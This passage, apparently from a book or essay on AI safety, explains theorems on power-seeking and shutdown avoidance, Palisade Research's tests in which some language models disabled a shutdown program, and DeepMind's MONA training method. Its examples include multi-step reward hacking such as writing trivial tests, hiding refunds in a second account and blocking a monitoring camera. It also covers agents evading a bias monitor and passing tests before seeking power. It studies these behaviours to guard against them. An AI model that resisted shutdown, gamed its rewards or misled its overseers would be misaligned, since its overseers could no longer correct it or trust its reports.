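| Left-hand room, at the spot where it can stay | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Right-hand room, at either spot | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An agent that cares only about the next step loses nothing by being in the left-hand room, because it can still reach either spot on that step. The missing option matters more as the agent becomes more patient.

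One of the main theorems is that, at every γ, at least as many arrangements of rewards favour moving to the right-hand room as favour moving to the left-hand one. The right-hand room offers everything the left-hand room does, and more. If an arrangement makes the left-hand room the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching places in the two rooms makes the right-hand room better. Every arrangement that favours the left therefore has a partner that favours the right.

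In this example, the theorem doesn't extend to shutdown, although Thorstad applies it to shutdown in his summary. Suppose every place gives 1 point except one, which gives 0, and γ is 0.5. Shutting down is better than going left if the zero is at the left-hand entrance or at the spot where the agent could stay. Going left is better only if the zero is at shutdown. Shutting down is therefore better in two cases and going left in one, because the agent has to pass through an entrance before it can settle in a room.

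For shutdown, Turner and colleagues use other theorems, which assume γ = 1. Only the long-run average reward then matters, so the entrance no longer counts. They prove that for most reward functions, such an agent tends not to end up in any particular place where it would stay forever. Shutdown is one such place, and because the agent can't leave it, the agent tends never to enter it.

How strongly a long horizon discourages shutdown depends on the alternatives. In the two-room example with random rewards and γ near 1, shutdown is the best move for about 24% of reward functions, going left for 29% and going right for 47%. At γ = 0, each move is best for a third of them. If the rooms had 1,000 places to stay instead of three, shutdown would be best for at most about one reward function in a thousand with γ near 1, but still for a third of them at γ = 0. A fully myopic agent compares only its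 immediate moves, so it has no special reason to avoid shutdown.

The theorems don't fully cover values of γ between these extremes. Power changes smoothly with γ, so a move that leads to more power at γ = 1 also does so at values close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave it to future work to show that a similar result holds for which move is best. They conjecture that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

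### Impatient agents may seek a different kind of power

A low discount factor γ doesn't remove the value of options. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that impatient agents might tend to gather short-term power and patient agents long-term power. When γ is 0, an agent has the most power in the states that give it the most options on the next step. When γ is 1, its power depends on where it can still end up. If it can stay where it is, no other move gives it more power, because staying keeps everything it could already reach within reach.

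Suppose one door leads to a hall with three side rooms, all of which lead to the same final room. A second door leads to a hall with only two side rooms, but the agent can stay in either of them forever. With random rewards as before, the first hall has a power of 0.75 for a very impatient agent, because only the choice among three side rooms matters to it, and 0.5 for a very patient one, because only the single final room does. The second hall has a power of 0.67 for both. The second hall therefore has more power than the first once γ exceeds 1/3.

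A person might likewise worry less about an impatient agent's long-term plans than about it grabbing whatever gives it the most freedom in the next minute. That would be a smaller danger in most situations, though not where a minute allows serious damage. Turner also proves that, for a wide range of decision-making methods, a larger share of an agent's possible settings leads to power-seeking as the power at stake grows. This fits the investment threshold, which falls as m rises.

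More power doesn't always make a move better. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to three destinations and a more direct route leads to only two of them. The first route has more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but it is the best choice for only a third of reward functions. For the rest, the more direct route is better. They caution that their theorems cover optimal agents in finite, fully visible environments, and don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

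### From keeping options open to taking control

Thorstad argues that the case for existential risk needs much more than instrumental convergence as Bostrom stated it. An agent may not pursue power even if power would help it reach its goals. Money would help most people, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. An agent that does pursue power may pursue only a little. To threaten humanity, it would have to want power so much that it would accept permanently disempowering humanity to get it.

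In his view, theorems about shutdown don't close this gap. An agent's resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't switch it off if it were already trying to take over, but not why it was trying to take over. Power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is just a good position for reaching one's goals, and an agent that wants to save the whales would seek that too.

This objection succeeds against the conclusion that catastrophe would follow, but an agent that resists being switched off can still do ordinary harm. The owner of the lamp shop may need to switch off an agent that keeps ordering faulty lamps. If the agent resists, the shop keeps losing money, even if the agent doesn't seek power outside it.

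In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks how much follows from rationality alone. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and assumes we know nothing about what she wants. He finds that even with randomly selected desires, she would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires and give her more choices later. He finds no such general bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

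According to Thorstad's summary, Gallow also doubts that a bias towards keeping options would lead Sia to disempower people. Doing so would leave her fewer agents to interact with, and so perhaps fewer options. She could also want to have options later without wanting to make them as secure as possible. But Gallow's result depends on knowing nothing about Sia's desires. Companies build agents to earn money, win customers or finish software projects, and resources help with nearly all of those goals, so the case for resource-gathering is stronger for these agents than for Sia.

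### Counting sheep and counting rewards

In one objection, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the two rooms offer, so by the logic of the theorems, going there is optimal for most reward functions. With 100 dream states, random rewards and γ near 1, Dreamland would be the best choice at least 96% of the time.

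He thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive answers. If agents would choose Dreamland, designers can easily remove the danger by offering every agent a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that all the dream states are much alike and treat them as one, then we can't predict what it will do from the number of states, and we learn little from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

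The second answer is surely the right one for the lamp-shop agent. Dreamland's variety wouldn't attract it, however great, since it can't sell lamps there. But it still wouldn't be willing to shut down, because it can't sell lamps after shutdown either. Dreamland is a good argument against counting states. It is a weaker objection to the older argument from Omohundro and Bostrom, which is based on what a particular goal requires.

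Counting reward functions has a similar weakness. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, each spot in the left-hand room at 2 and each spot in the right-hand room at 1. It will shut itself down, because it acts on the values it has, even though most rearrangements of these numbers would make it avoid shutdown. The rearrangements matter only if training could easily have produced them. Thorstad compares this to a person who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Listing crimes the person could have preferred doesn't make any of those preferences more likely.

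Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They acknowledge that some arrangements of rewards are more likely than others and that designers try to specify good ones. But they think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. In later theorems, Turner also counts the settings of a decision procedure, such as the parameters that determine which goal it pursues. He points out that useful training methods can often produce agents with many different goals, which makes the count more relevant to training, though it still doesn't show how likely each goal is.

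Thorstad also expects a superintelligent agent to learn enough about morality to see that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. This extends his point about broad training and is open to the same objection, that an agent can understand a goal without pursuing it. Turner had already raised that objection to a simpler version of the idea. The theorems can't settle whether an agent that understands morality would act on it, because they take the agent's rewards as given.

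### Ending the episode before power pays

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues for existential risk from six premises. They are that (1) by 2070, it will be feasible to build powerful AI agents, (2) there will be strong incentives to build them, (3) it will be much harder to build agents with the right objectives than agents that merely look attractive to deploy, (4) some agents with the wrong objectives will seek power over people, (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity has lost all control, and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates his argument and lists as one of the argument's preconditions that some systems pursue goals consistently over long periods.

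A short-horizon agent doesn't meet that precondition. Taking control of anything large takes time, so an agent that cares only about the next hour gains nothing from a plan that succeeds next year. But if an agent could get money or computers within minutes and use them within the hour, it would have a reason to do so. A horizon that is short for a person may also be long for a program that takes thousands of steps in that time.

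Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter designed an agent in 2020 to close this loophole. Their *boxed myopic* agent runs on a computer in a sealed room, where a human operator gives it tasks and rewards. It tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode. If the operator opens the door to leave, the episode ends.

The box and the short horizon each cover a weakness of the other. An agent with long-term goals might get around a box by persuading the operator to do something for it outside, and a short episode wouldn't stop an agent that could quickly gain power through the internet. With both, the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, and it can no longer receive reward by the time the operator is outside. It could persuade the operator to leave and take over a bank, but it would get no reward for doing so.

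Cohen and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this agent eventually has no incentive to seek power outside the room. The proof needs some assumptions, including one about which models of the world the agent will come to believe. If the agent wrongly believed that events outside could affect its reward, it might try to influence them. It could also still manipulate the operator inside the room, where rewards count.

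The design also limits what the agent can do for its owner. It can recommend a lamp supplier, but the operator has to reward the recommendation before anyone has bought a lamp, just as customers rated a chatbot's advice before they received the television. If the reward comes early enough to keep the agent from profiting from outside power, it comes before the operator can know how the advice turned out.

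In a 2024 article in *Science*, Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed that the law forbid developers to build sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents*, and that governments control the resources needed to build them. They argued that testing such agents first wouldn't be enough, because a capable agent with long-term goals could recognise a test, behave well until it was over, and seek power afterwards. A short-sighted agent would have less reason to do this, because good behaviour now would earn it nothing in a later episode.

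It is hard to decide where to set the limit. No single discount factor is safe in every case, since the threshold falls as the possible gain rises. A limit on episode length would be easier to check, but a developer could run many short episodes in a row and pass notes from each to the next. The resulting system might carry out a plan over months even if no episode lasted more than an hour. Carlsmith's second premise is also a problem for the proposal, because developers have a strong incentive to build agents with the horizon that the law would restrict. A shop owner, for example, wants an agent that will run the shop well all year.

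### Would a true sub-goal limit itself?

Perhaps the horizon matters less than how the agent treats its sub-goals. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, imagine someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. He has milk, eggs and flour, but no cocoa powder, so he adopts the sub-goal of getting some. If he wrecked the oven while getting the cocoa, he couldn't bake the cake. His sub-goal is therefore to get cocoa without spoiling the other things the cake depends on.

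An agent that wanted cocoa for its own sake would have no such limit. On this view, agents that seek resources only as a means should be easier to live with than Bostrom's thesis suggests, because each sub-goal has to leave room for the others. An agent that takes on a sub-goal for a person could likewise assume that the person has other plans it mustn't disrupt.

The idea accurately describes a good planner, which pursues each sub-goal without disrupting the others. Sussman's blocks program went wrong because it pursued "A on B" without regard to "B on C". But this limit protects only what the rest of the plan needs. Wentworth and Lorell themselves say that the baker doesn't care if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. He will be polite to the shopkeeper while he needs her to sell him cocoa, and may stop once he has it.

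The self-limiting argument also fits general resources such as money less well. Cocoa takes up a little money and cupboard space that other ingredients might need. But money helps with every ingredient, so the other sub-goals give the baker no reason to stop earning it until earning gets in the way of baking. A short horizon would add a limit here, because an agent with ten minutes left has little use for another hour's wages.

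*Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, an older entry on the AI safety website Arbital, uses much the same observation to make agents look more dangerous. It argues that every competent agent needs to be able to reach one sub-goal without "stomping on" a later one, so an agent that wants only paperclips can acquire resources about as well as one that wants resources for their own sake. Both uses can be right, because the skill keeps an agent from sabotaging its own plan. That protects people who are part of the plan, but it also makes the agent more effective against anyone else.

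The self-limiting argument also assumes that a sub-goal stays a sub-goal. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that minds separate sub-goals from final goals so neatly. In *An analogy that points at one way I think the instrumental/terminal goal distinction is confused*, he compares goals to genes. Later genes came to depend on ones that evolved earlier, so although an early gene could in principle be replaced, it is hard to do so without breaking the rest. People's strategies for reaching their early goals can likewise "become crystallized" and give rise to further strategies. A shop agent that has built all its plans around a large cash reserve might keep defending the reserve long after it stops needing it.

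That may be closer to how trained systems behave. The agent that collected keys instead of opening chests had a sub-goal with no limit, and the language models that kept reducing emissions after their instructions changed didn't drop that sub-goal once it had served its purpose. The self-limiting argument sets a useful standard for designers, but existing training methods don't reliably meet it.

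### Language models and the off switch

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risky behaviour in AI systems, tested whether language models avoid shutdown. It gave models a series of tasks and warned them partway through that a program would soon shut them down. Some models disabled the program in some runs and carried on working, even when their instructions told them to allow the shutdown.

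Researchers at Google DeepMind responded that the models had received conflicting instructions to finish the tasks and to let themselves be shut down. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown took priority, the models they tested complied. Palisade then tried clearer instructions of its own and reported that some models still resisted. The wording evidently matters a lot, but it may not explain every case.

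A model that understands its instructions and still disables the program may be following Bostrom's logic, having worked out that it can't finish the tasks if it is off. Or training may have rewarded it so consistently for finishing tasks that it pushes past any obstacle, without considering what shutdown would mean for it. It may also be acting out a story about a rebellious computer, as the small model in the marshmallow test acted out a child's impatience. These explanations call for different remedies, and counting how often models resist doesn't show which one applies.

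Changing the test would help show why a model disables the program. If it does so only while it has tasks left, it probably treats staying on as a means of finishing them, or has simply learned to get past obstacles. If it also does so after the last task, the behavior has another cause, such as an attachment to staying on or a role the model is playing. Researchers could also replace the shutdown with an obstacle that blocks the work but leaves the model running. A model that removes this obstacle as often as it disables the program is probably not concerned with shutdown in particular.

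Neither explanation based on the task requires a long horizon. The shutdown in these tests came in the middle of the work, so even a model whose goals covered only its current session would have had an incentive to resist. A short horizon removes that incentive only if the shutdown comes after the last step that affects those goals, or if stopping would achieve them equally well.

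## Can training be short-sighted and still produce useful long-run behaviour?

The shop owner wants orders that are good for the whole year, from an agent that doesn't scheme that far ahead. If the agent looks only one order ahead, somebody else has to judge what that order will lead to.

Paul Christiano proposed something like this in 2014, which he called an *approval-directed agent*. At each decision, the agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after thinking it through, and takes the one with the highest rating rather than working towards an outcome. Arbital's copy of Christiano's essay, *Approval directed agents*, opens with the worry that if machines as intelligent as people pursue their own objectives, those objectives may shape the future as much as ours do. Christiano expected approval to bring most of the benefits of a goal while being easier to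 define and less sensitive to mistakes. The overseer judges only the next action, whereas scoring outcomes may require evaluating the entire future. The agent wouldn't lie to its overseer, because the overseer wouldn't want it to, although *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* warns that this sounds much simpler than it is.

### Immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method along these lines at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an agent to choose the action a in state s that maximises

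r(s, a) + E[v(s′)],

which is the reward for this step plus the expected value of the next state, s′. MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's judgement:

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a).

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the *approval*, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The agent maximises this sum one step at a time, as if γ were 0, so only the approval accounts for later steps.

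In the lamp shop, an order of cheap lamps earns $1,500 now. If the owner knows how often those lamps fail, she sets the approval at −$900, so the order scores $600 and the agent buys the reliable lamps, which score $1,000. If she doesn't know, she sets the approval at zero and the agent buys the cheap lamps. MONA is meant for a different problem and doesn't improve anyone's forecasts.

Suppose the agent can open a second bank account for $50 and pay all refunds from it. Its reward depends on a profit figure that excludes that account. With cheap lamps all year, recorded profit would then be about $78,000 instead of $42,000, although the shop would be no better off. Ordinary training credits the act of opening the account with the extra $36,000 in later rewards, so the agent learns to do it. Under MONA, opening the account costs $50 and is rewarded only by the owner's approval. If she sees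 no use for a second account, the agent doesn't learn to open one, even if she doesn't suspect a trick.

Farquhar and colleagues call such a scheme *multi-step reward hacking*. It involves at least two steps that together earn an undeserved high score, though neither would on its own. The account has no effect until the agent pays refunds from it.

### What the agent has reason to influence

Farquhar and colleagues state the difference as a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling it. To find these incentives, they draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The agent has a control incentive over a part of the diagram exactly when a path of arrows leads from its action, through that part, to a reward it is maximising. The theorem compares an agent's incentives when it chooses its action at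 step i:

- With ordinary training, it has a control incentive over the state its action produces, all later states, and every reward from step i to the end.
- With MONA, it has a control incentive only over the state its action produces, the immediate reward and the approval for that step.

The proof traces how an action affects one state, which affects the next, and so on up to the last reward. Ordinary training adds up all the rewards along the way, so every state matters to the choice of action. Under MONA, later rewards still exist but don't count towards that choice, so the agent gains nothing by controlling a later state.

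The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval, for example by persuading the owner that a second account will simplify the bookkeeping. The theorem also covers only the agent's incentives, so an agent may still take the first step of a trick because that step happens to score well, and later exploit the position it has reached. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than deliberately searching for tricks, but it means they can't prove that short-sighted training rules out any particular class of tricks.

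### Tests that are easy to pass

In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, had two turns to solve a programming problem. In the first turn, it wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output, and a fixed copy of the model rated whether they were valid and correct. In the second turn, it wrote the program, which was scored by how many of those tests it passed. The program's score counted ten times as much as the rating of the tests. No part of the reward was meant to encourage tests that covered the problem well.

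Suppose the problem is to count certain items in a list. The model can write tests whose correct answer is always zero, and then a program that always returns zero. The tests are correct and the program passes them all, but the program is useless.

Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with each method, using the same rewards. Ordinary training also credited the test-writing turn with the program's score, while MONA credited each turn only with its own score. After ordinary training, the model wrote easy tests and earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on tests it hadn't written. MONA produced a lower measured reward and better programs. Models in both groups tried easy tests during training, but only ordinary training taught them to keep doing so.

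Both methods gave feedback on each turn, so that can't explain the difference. If a designer rates every step but lets the agent add up the ratings over the whole task, the agent still has a reason to write easy tests.

The way the tests were rated may have helped MONA, though. Filan (2025) interviewed David Lindner, one of the method's developers, and pointed out that easy tests are just as correct as thorough ones. A rater that scored only correctness would give a short-sighted agent no reason to avoid easy tests. Lindner replied that the rater probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, although its instructions didn't ask for this, and that the team hadn't tried a rater that scored only correctness. He thinks the set-up is realistic, because a person would also find ten nearly identical tests odd. MONA may therefore depend on an overseer who rates the first step of a trick slightly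 lower than the honest alternative, even if she doesn't recognise the trick.

In a second experiment, a model that reviewed loan applications learned to let nationality affect its decisions under ordinary training, despite a monitor meant to prevent this, but not under MONA. Another experiment, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The agents could have gained by agreeing to let each other win cheaply. They sometimes tried this under ordinary training but never settled on it, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA would prevent it.

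### A camera that the agent can block

Farquhar and colleagues studied longer tasks using a simple grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. Each box earns 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in, so the agent is supposed to deliver only one. If the agent blocks the camera first, it can deliver two. This scores higher because it would take 100 extra steps to cancel out the second point, and an episode lasts at most 50.

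The researchers could set the agent's horizon to any number of steps. The agent counted its own rewards up to the horizon and relied on approval for everything beyond it. They calculated the approval from a policy that delivered one box as intended, then added random errors to imitate a worse overseer. As the horizon grows, an agent with noisy approval can go through three stages:

1. **Failure.** The horizon is too short for the agent to see the reward for a box, and the errors in the approval lead it astray.
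2. **Intended behaviour.** The agent can see far enough ahead to deliver one box despite the errors.
3. **Reward hacking.** The agent can see the reward for the second box, so it blocks the camera.

With accurate approval, a one-step horizon was enough to produce the intended behaviour. Noisier approval required a longer horizon, but even with large approval errors, some horizons gave good results without reward hacking.

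The researchers could recognise the middle stage because they knew what cheating looked like. A designer who tracked only the measured reward would see it rise again when the agent started blocking the camera, and might mistake this for an improvement.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the released data for agents that learned this task by trial and error. Ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. This confirms the published contrast, but Heath didn't repeat the full training.

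Heath also replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. One simple classifier estimated how likely an action was to belong to the intended behaviour, another estimated how likely it was to belong to cheating, and the difference between the two estimates became the reward. The best resulting agent didn't cheat, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. One classifier had also learned to recognise cheating, which is help that MONA's overseer is supposed to do without. The experiment therefore tells us little about how well MONA works with an imperfect overseer.

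### When approval depends on results

An overseer's approval can make a short-sighted agent very capable. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the next state under an optimal policy, the agent learns an optimal policy. The approval then works like the exact exit values in the two-door room. If the approval equals the value an expert would achieve from the next state, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

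Suppose an expert always leaves the room by the near door, two steps away, and then takes 14 steps to the goal. From the far door, five steps away, she would need only four more. An agent that copied her would take 16 steps. If she instead tells the agent how many steps she would need from each door, it compares 2 + 14 steps with 5 + 4 and takes the far door, so it needs at most nine steps.

Both proofs measure success by the reward the designer specified, including any mistakes in it. If the approval equalled the true value of recorded profit, the agent would open the second bank account. Filan notes that in this case MONA is just ordinary reinforcement learning. MONA's safety depends on an overseer who credits an action with later rewards only when she understands how they come about.

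Basing approval on what an action leads to can bring back the unwanted behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. After the agent's first step, a second, unchanging model completed the review, and the score of its decision was used as approval for that step. The agent learned to influence the second model, and nationality affected the decisions again. The agent couldn't coordinate with its own later actions, but it could still learn which first steps led to high scores, because the approval rewarded those steps regardless of how they achieved their result.

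Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to form the approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The more the approval depends on what the agent actually achieves, the more it works like an ordinary reward.

| How the overseer forms her approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| She imagines finishing the task herself | She rejects good steps that she couldn't follow up |
| She judges how useful the step will be if the agent continues | The agent may persuade her that a useless step is useful |
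| She asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecast may count on a trick she doesn't know about |
| She finishes the task in a simulation and uses her score | The agent may lead her to complete a trick without noticing |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulation | Any trick that works in the simulation earns approval |
| She waits for the real result and credits each step accordingly | Training is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

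The main experiments used the second method. Which one best balances safety and performance in a realistic task is still an open question.

A better forecast can make approval less safe. Filan argues that the overseer goes wrong if she correctly expects a step to lead to a high score but doesn't know how the agent will get it. She is fine if she doesn't notice that the high score is coming, or if she notices and also sees the trick behind it. Lindner thinks people are rarely in the unsafe position when they imagine a plan for themselves, but he agrees that a prediction market could put them there. In the shop, traders could correctly predict that a second account will raise recorded profit to $78,000, and an owner who looked only at their forecast would approve the account. Filan adds that an agent might hand the work to another program or company. The overseer could then check the goal it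 was given but not foresee its methods.

### Foresight and hindsight

These results seem to conflict with those of RLHS, a method Liang and colleagues used to make a shopping chatbot more honest. They based the chatbot's ratings on simulated outcomes, which it couldn't improve by lying.

The two methods address different faults. In the shop, each would catch what the other missed:

| What the agent does | Approval based on foresight | Rating after a simulated outcome |
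|---|---|---|
| Falsely claims that the cheap lamps never fail | The owner believes it and approves | The lamps fail, and the rating is low |
| Opens a second account to hide refunds | The owner sees no use for it and doesn't approve | Recorded profit is high, and so is the rating |

A false claim about the lamps is single-step reward hacking, because one answer is enough to earn the undeserved rating. Hiding the refunds takes several steps. (The second row assumes that the simulation includes the hidden account and that the rater sees only the recorded profit.)

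The case for hindsight holds when a rater who sees the outcome can tell whether it is good, and the agent can't affect what the simulation shows. Both conditions are plausible for a conversation about one television. The case for foresight is stronger when an agent takes many actions and could tamper with the evidence people use to judge its work. But the case for foresight also requires that preparing a trick doesn't look better to the overseer than honest work.

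Farquhar and colleagues expect foresight to be safer for future systems that surpass people, provided other methods help overseers judge individual steps. Their loan experiment supports the warning about hindsight, but it didn't test RLHS. Approval in the experiment was simply the score of a decision, and no rater examined how the agent had obtained it. Lindner suggested to Filan that a person who watches a simulated future may become suspicious of it, a possibility the experiment didn't include.

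### Ngo's case against myopic training

Richard Ngo had argued in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020) that this kind of training isn't worth its cost. Part of his case is mathematical. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of an action. A far-sighted agent would learn to rank actions in the same way from the reward

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. Suppose the overseer gives an action 10 points and the best next action 8, and γ is 0.9. The equivalent reward is 10 − 7.2 = 2.8. A far-sighted agent adds the discounted 7.2 for what comes next and arrives at 10 again. Ngo concluded that every short-sighted training set-up has a far-sighted equivalent.

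Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, accepted the equivalence but saw no reason to make the conversion, because the overseer has already worked out how good each action is and a far-sighted agent would have to work it out again from the rewards. He thought the more important difference was the effect of human mistakes. A small error in a reward for outcomes can make a catastrophic plan score highest, while a small error in approval is unlikely to do so. In the boat race, for example, a person approving individual actions wouldn't have approved of going in circles. Turner added that even random behaviour is optimal for some reward function, so the equivalence shows little about which behaviour approval produces.

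Ngo doubted that approval would stay harmless if it had to produce a capable agent. An overseer who wants an agent to collect berries has to approve of actions she expects to lead to more berries. These include gaining resources and power, so the usual dangerous sub-goals return. Shah answered that the overseer would disapprove once she saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo replied that she could then penalise the same behaviour through an ordinary reward. They disagreed mainly about whether people judge actions better than they score outcomes. Shah thought they do, and that overseers with AI assistance could remain more capable than the agents they judge.

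Training with approval makes the overseer's job harder. When an agent sends an email, an ordinary trainer can give it no reward at first and wait for the reply, and the agent then learns whether the email helped. An overseer who uses approval has to judge the email at once. Shah suggested that she could watch the whole task and then rate each action. Ngo objected that if a series of actions had misled her about the result, she would approve every one of them. The loan experiment supports Ngo's objection, because cheating returned as soon as approval depended on results.

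Ngo also argued that an agent can manipulate an overseer's imagination. In his example, as Filan recounts it, an AI writes a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines how the book will continue and likes what she imagines, perhaps because she expects it to sell well. She doesn't realise that the book will be propaganda for AI. Lindner accepts that writing such a book could be the best policy under MONA, but he doubts that training would find it. Training changes an agent gradually, and the early steps of such a plan are unlikely to earn more approval than honest ones.

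Filan isn't fully convinced. He imagines an AI that designs chemicals and happens to find one that makes people slightly dazed and content. If its overseer foresees that she will enjoy the effect and approves, training will push the AI towards stronger versions. Lindner agrees that MONA would fail in this case. How likely such cases are depends mostly on how the overseer decides what to approve.

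### Could the model still want something later?

Ngo and Shah agreed that short-sighted training needn't produce a short-sighted model. The training rewards only the next step, but to predict how an owner will rate an order, a model has to work out what she expects the order to lead to. If her approval is any good, this means thinking about the rest of the year, so the model learns how to plan for the long term.

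A model that can plan for the long term may also develop long-term goals. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that reach beyond the training episode. He thinks this applies both to long episodes and to short ones designed to encourage long-term optimisation. MONA seems to fit the second case, since its approval rewards actions for being useful later.

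Farquhar and colleagues don't claim to solve this problem. They say a model with an established character might pursue reward hacks that its training never encouraged. A model can also learn the wrong goal from the right reward, as the key collector did. Even the boxed myopic agent is safe only if it actually maximises the reward of the current episode.

The MONA experiments give little evidence about whether models trained this way acquire long-run goals, because the language models had only two turns and the grid agents simply maximised the numbers they received. A researcher could test for such goals by training a model with MONA on short steps and then giving it a longer task. If the model regularly gave up approval now to gain something several steps later, it would have acquired goals that MONA hadn't rewarded.

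### Cheating in one step and missing a brilliant move

MONA doesn't stop an agent from cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, some models wrote programs that recognised each test input and returned the expected output. The researchers discouraged this by penalising long programs. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such cheating is usually easier to detect than cheating spread over many steps, but each step must be short enough for the overseer to judge.

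Lindner told Filan that designers should use the longest step in which an agent can't do catastrophic harm or start something people can't undo. For a research task, they might judge an hour of work at a time instead of a whole day. He also said that training a chatbot on ratings of single answers is already much like MONA. Such training can produce flattery because flattery needs only one answer to succeed.

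A bigger drawback of MONA may be that it misses good ideas that nobody understands in advance. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move in the second game that looked like a mistake to top players but later proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made this move difficult or impossible to learn, because an overseer wouldn't have seen its value.

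Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the loss may be smaller. Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, and a top player might have rated it highly. People understood some other discoveries by Go programs only after about ten more moves, but that is a short stretch of a 200-move game. He suggests training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses that player. Lindner expects that MONA agents could go well beyond human ability, because people can recognise good ideas they couldn't have had themselves, as he often does with research proposals. No one can say how large the loss would be without an experiment like Filan's.

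Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, in which developers could mostly detect and correct cheating. They see a stronger case for it when the monitor is unreliable and even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to hide its behaviour instead of changing it.

In 2025, the follow-up Lindner most wanted was a realistic demonstration. The team had first tried more complex tasks, but the agents available then rarely found a sensible strategy for training to reinforce. He expected this to be much easier with newer models.
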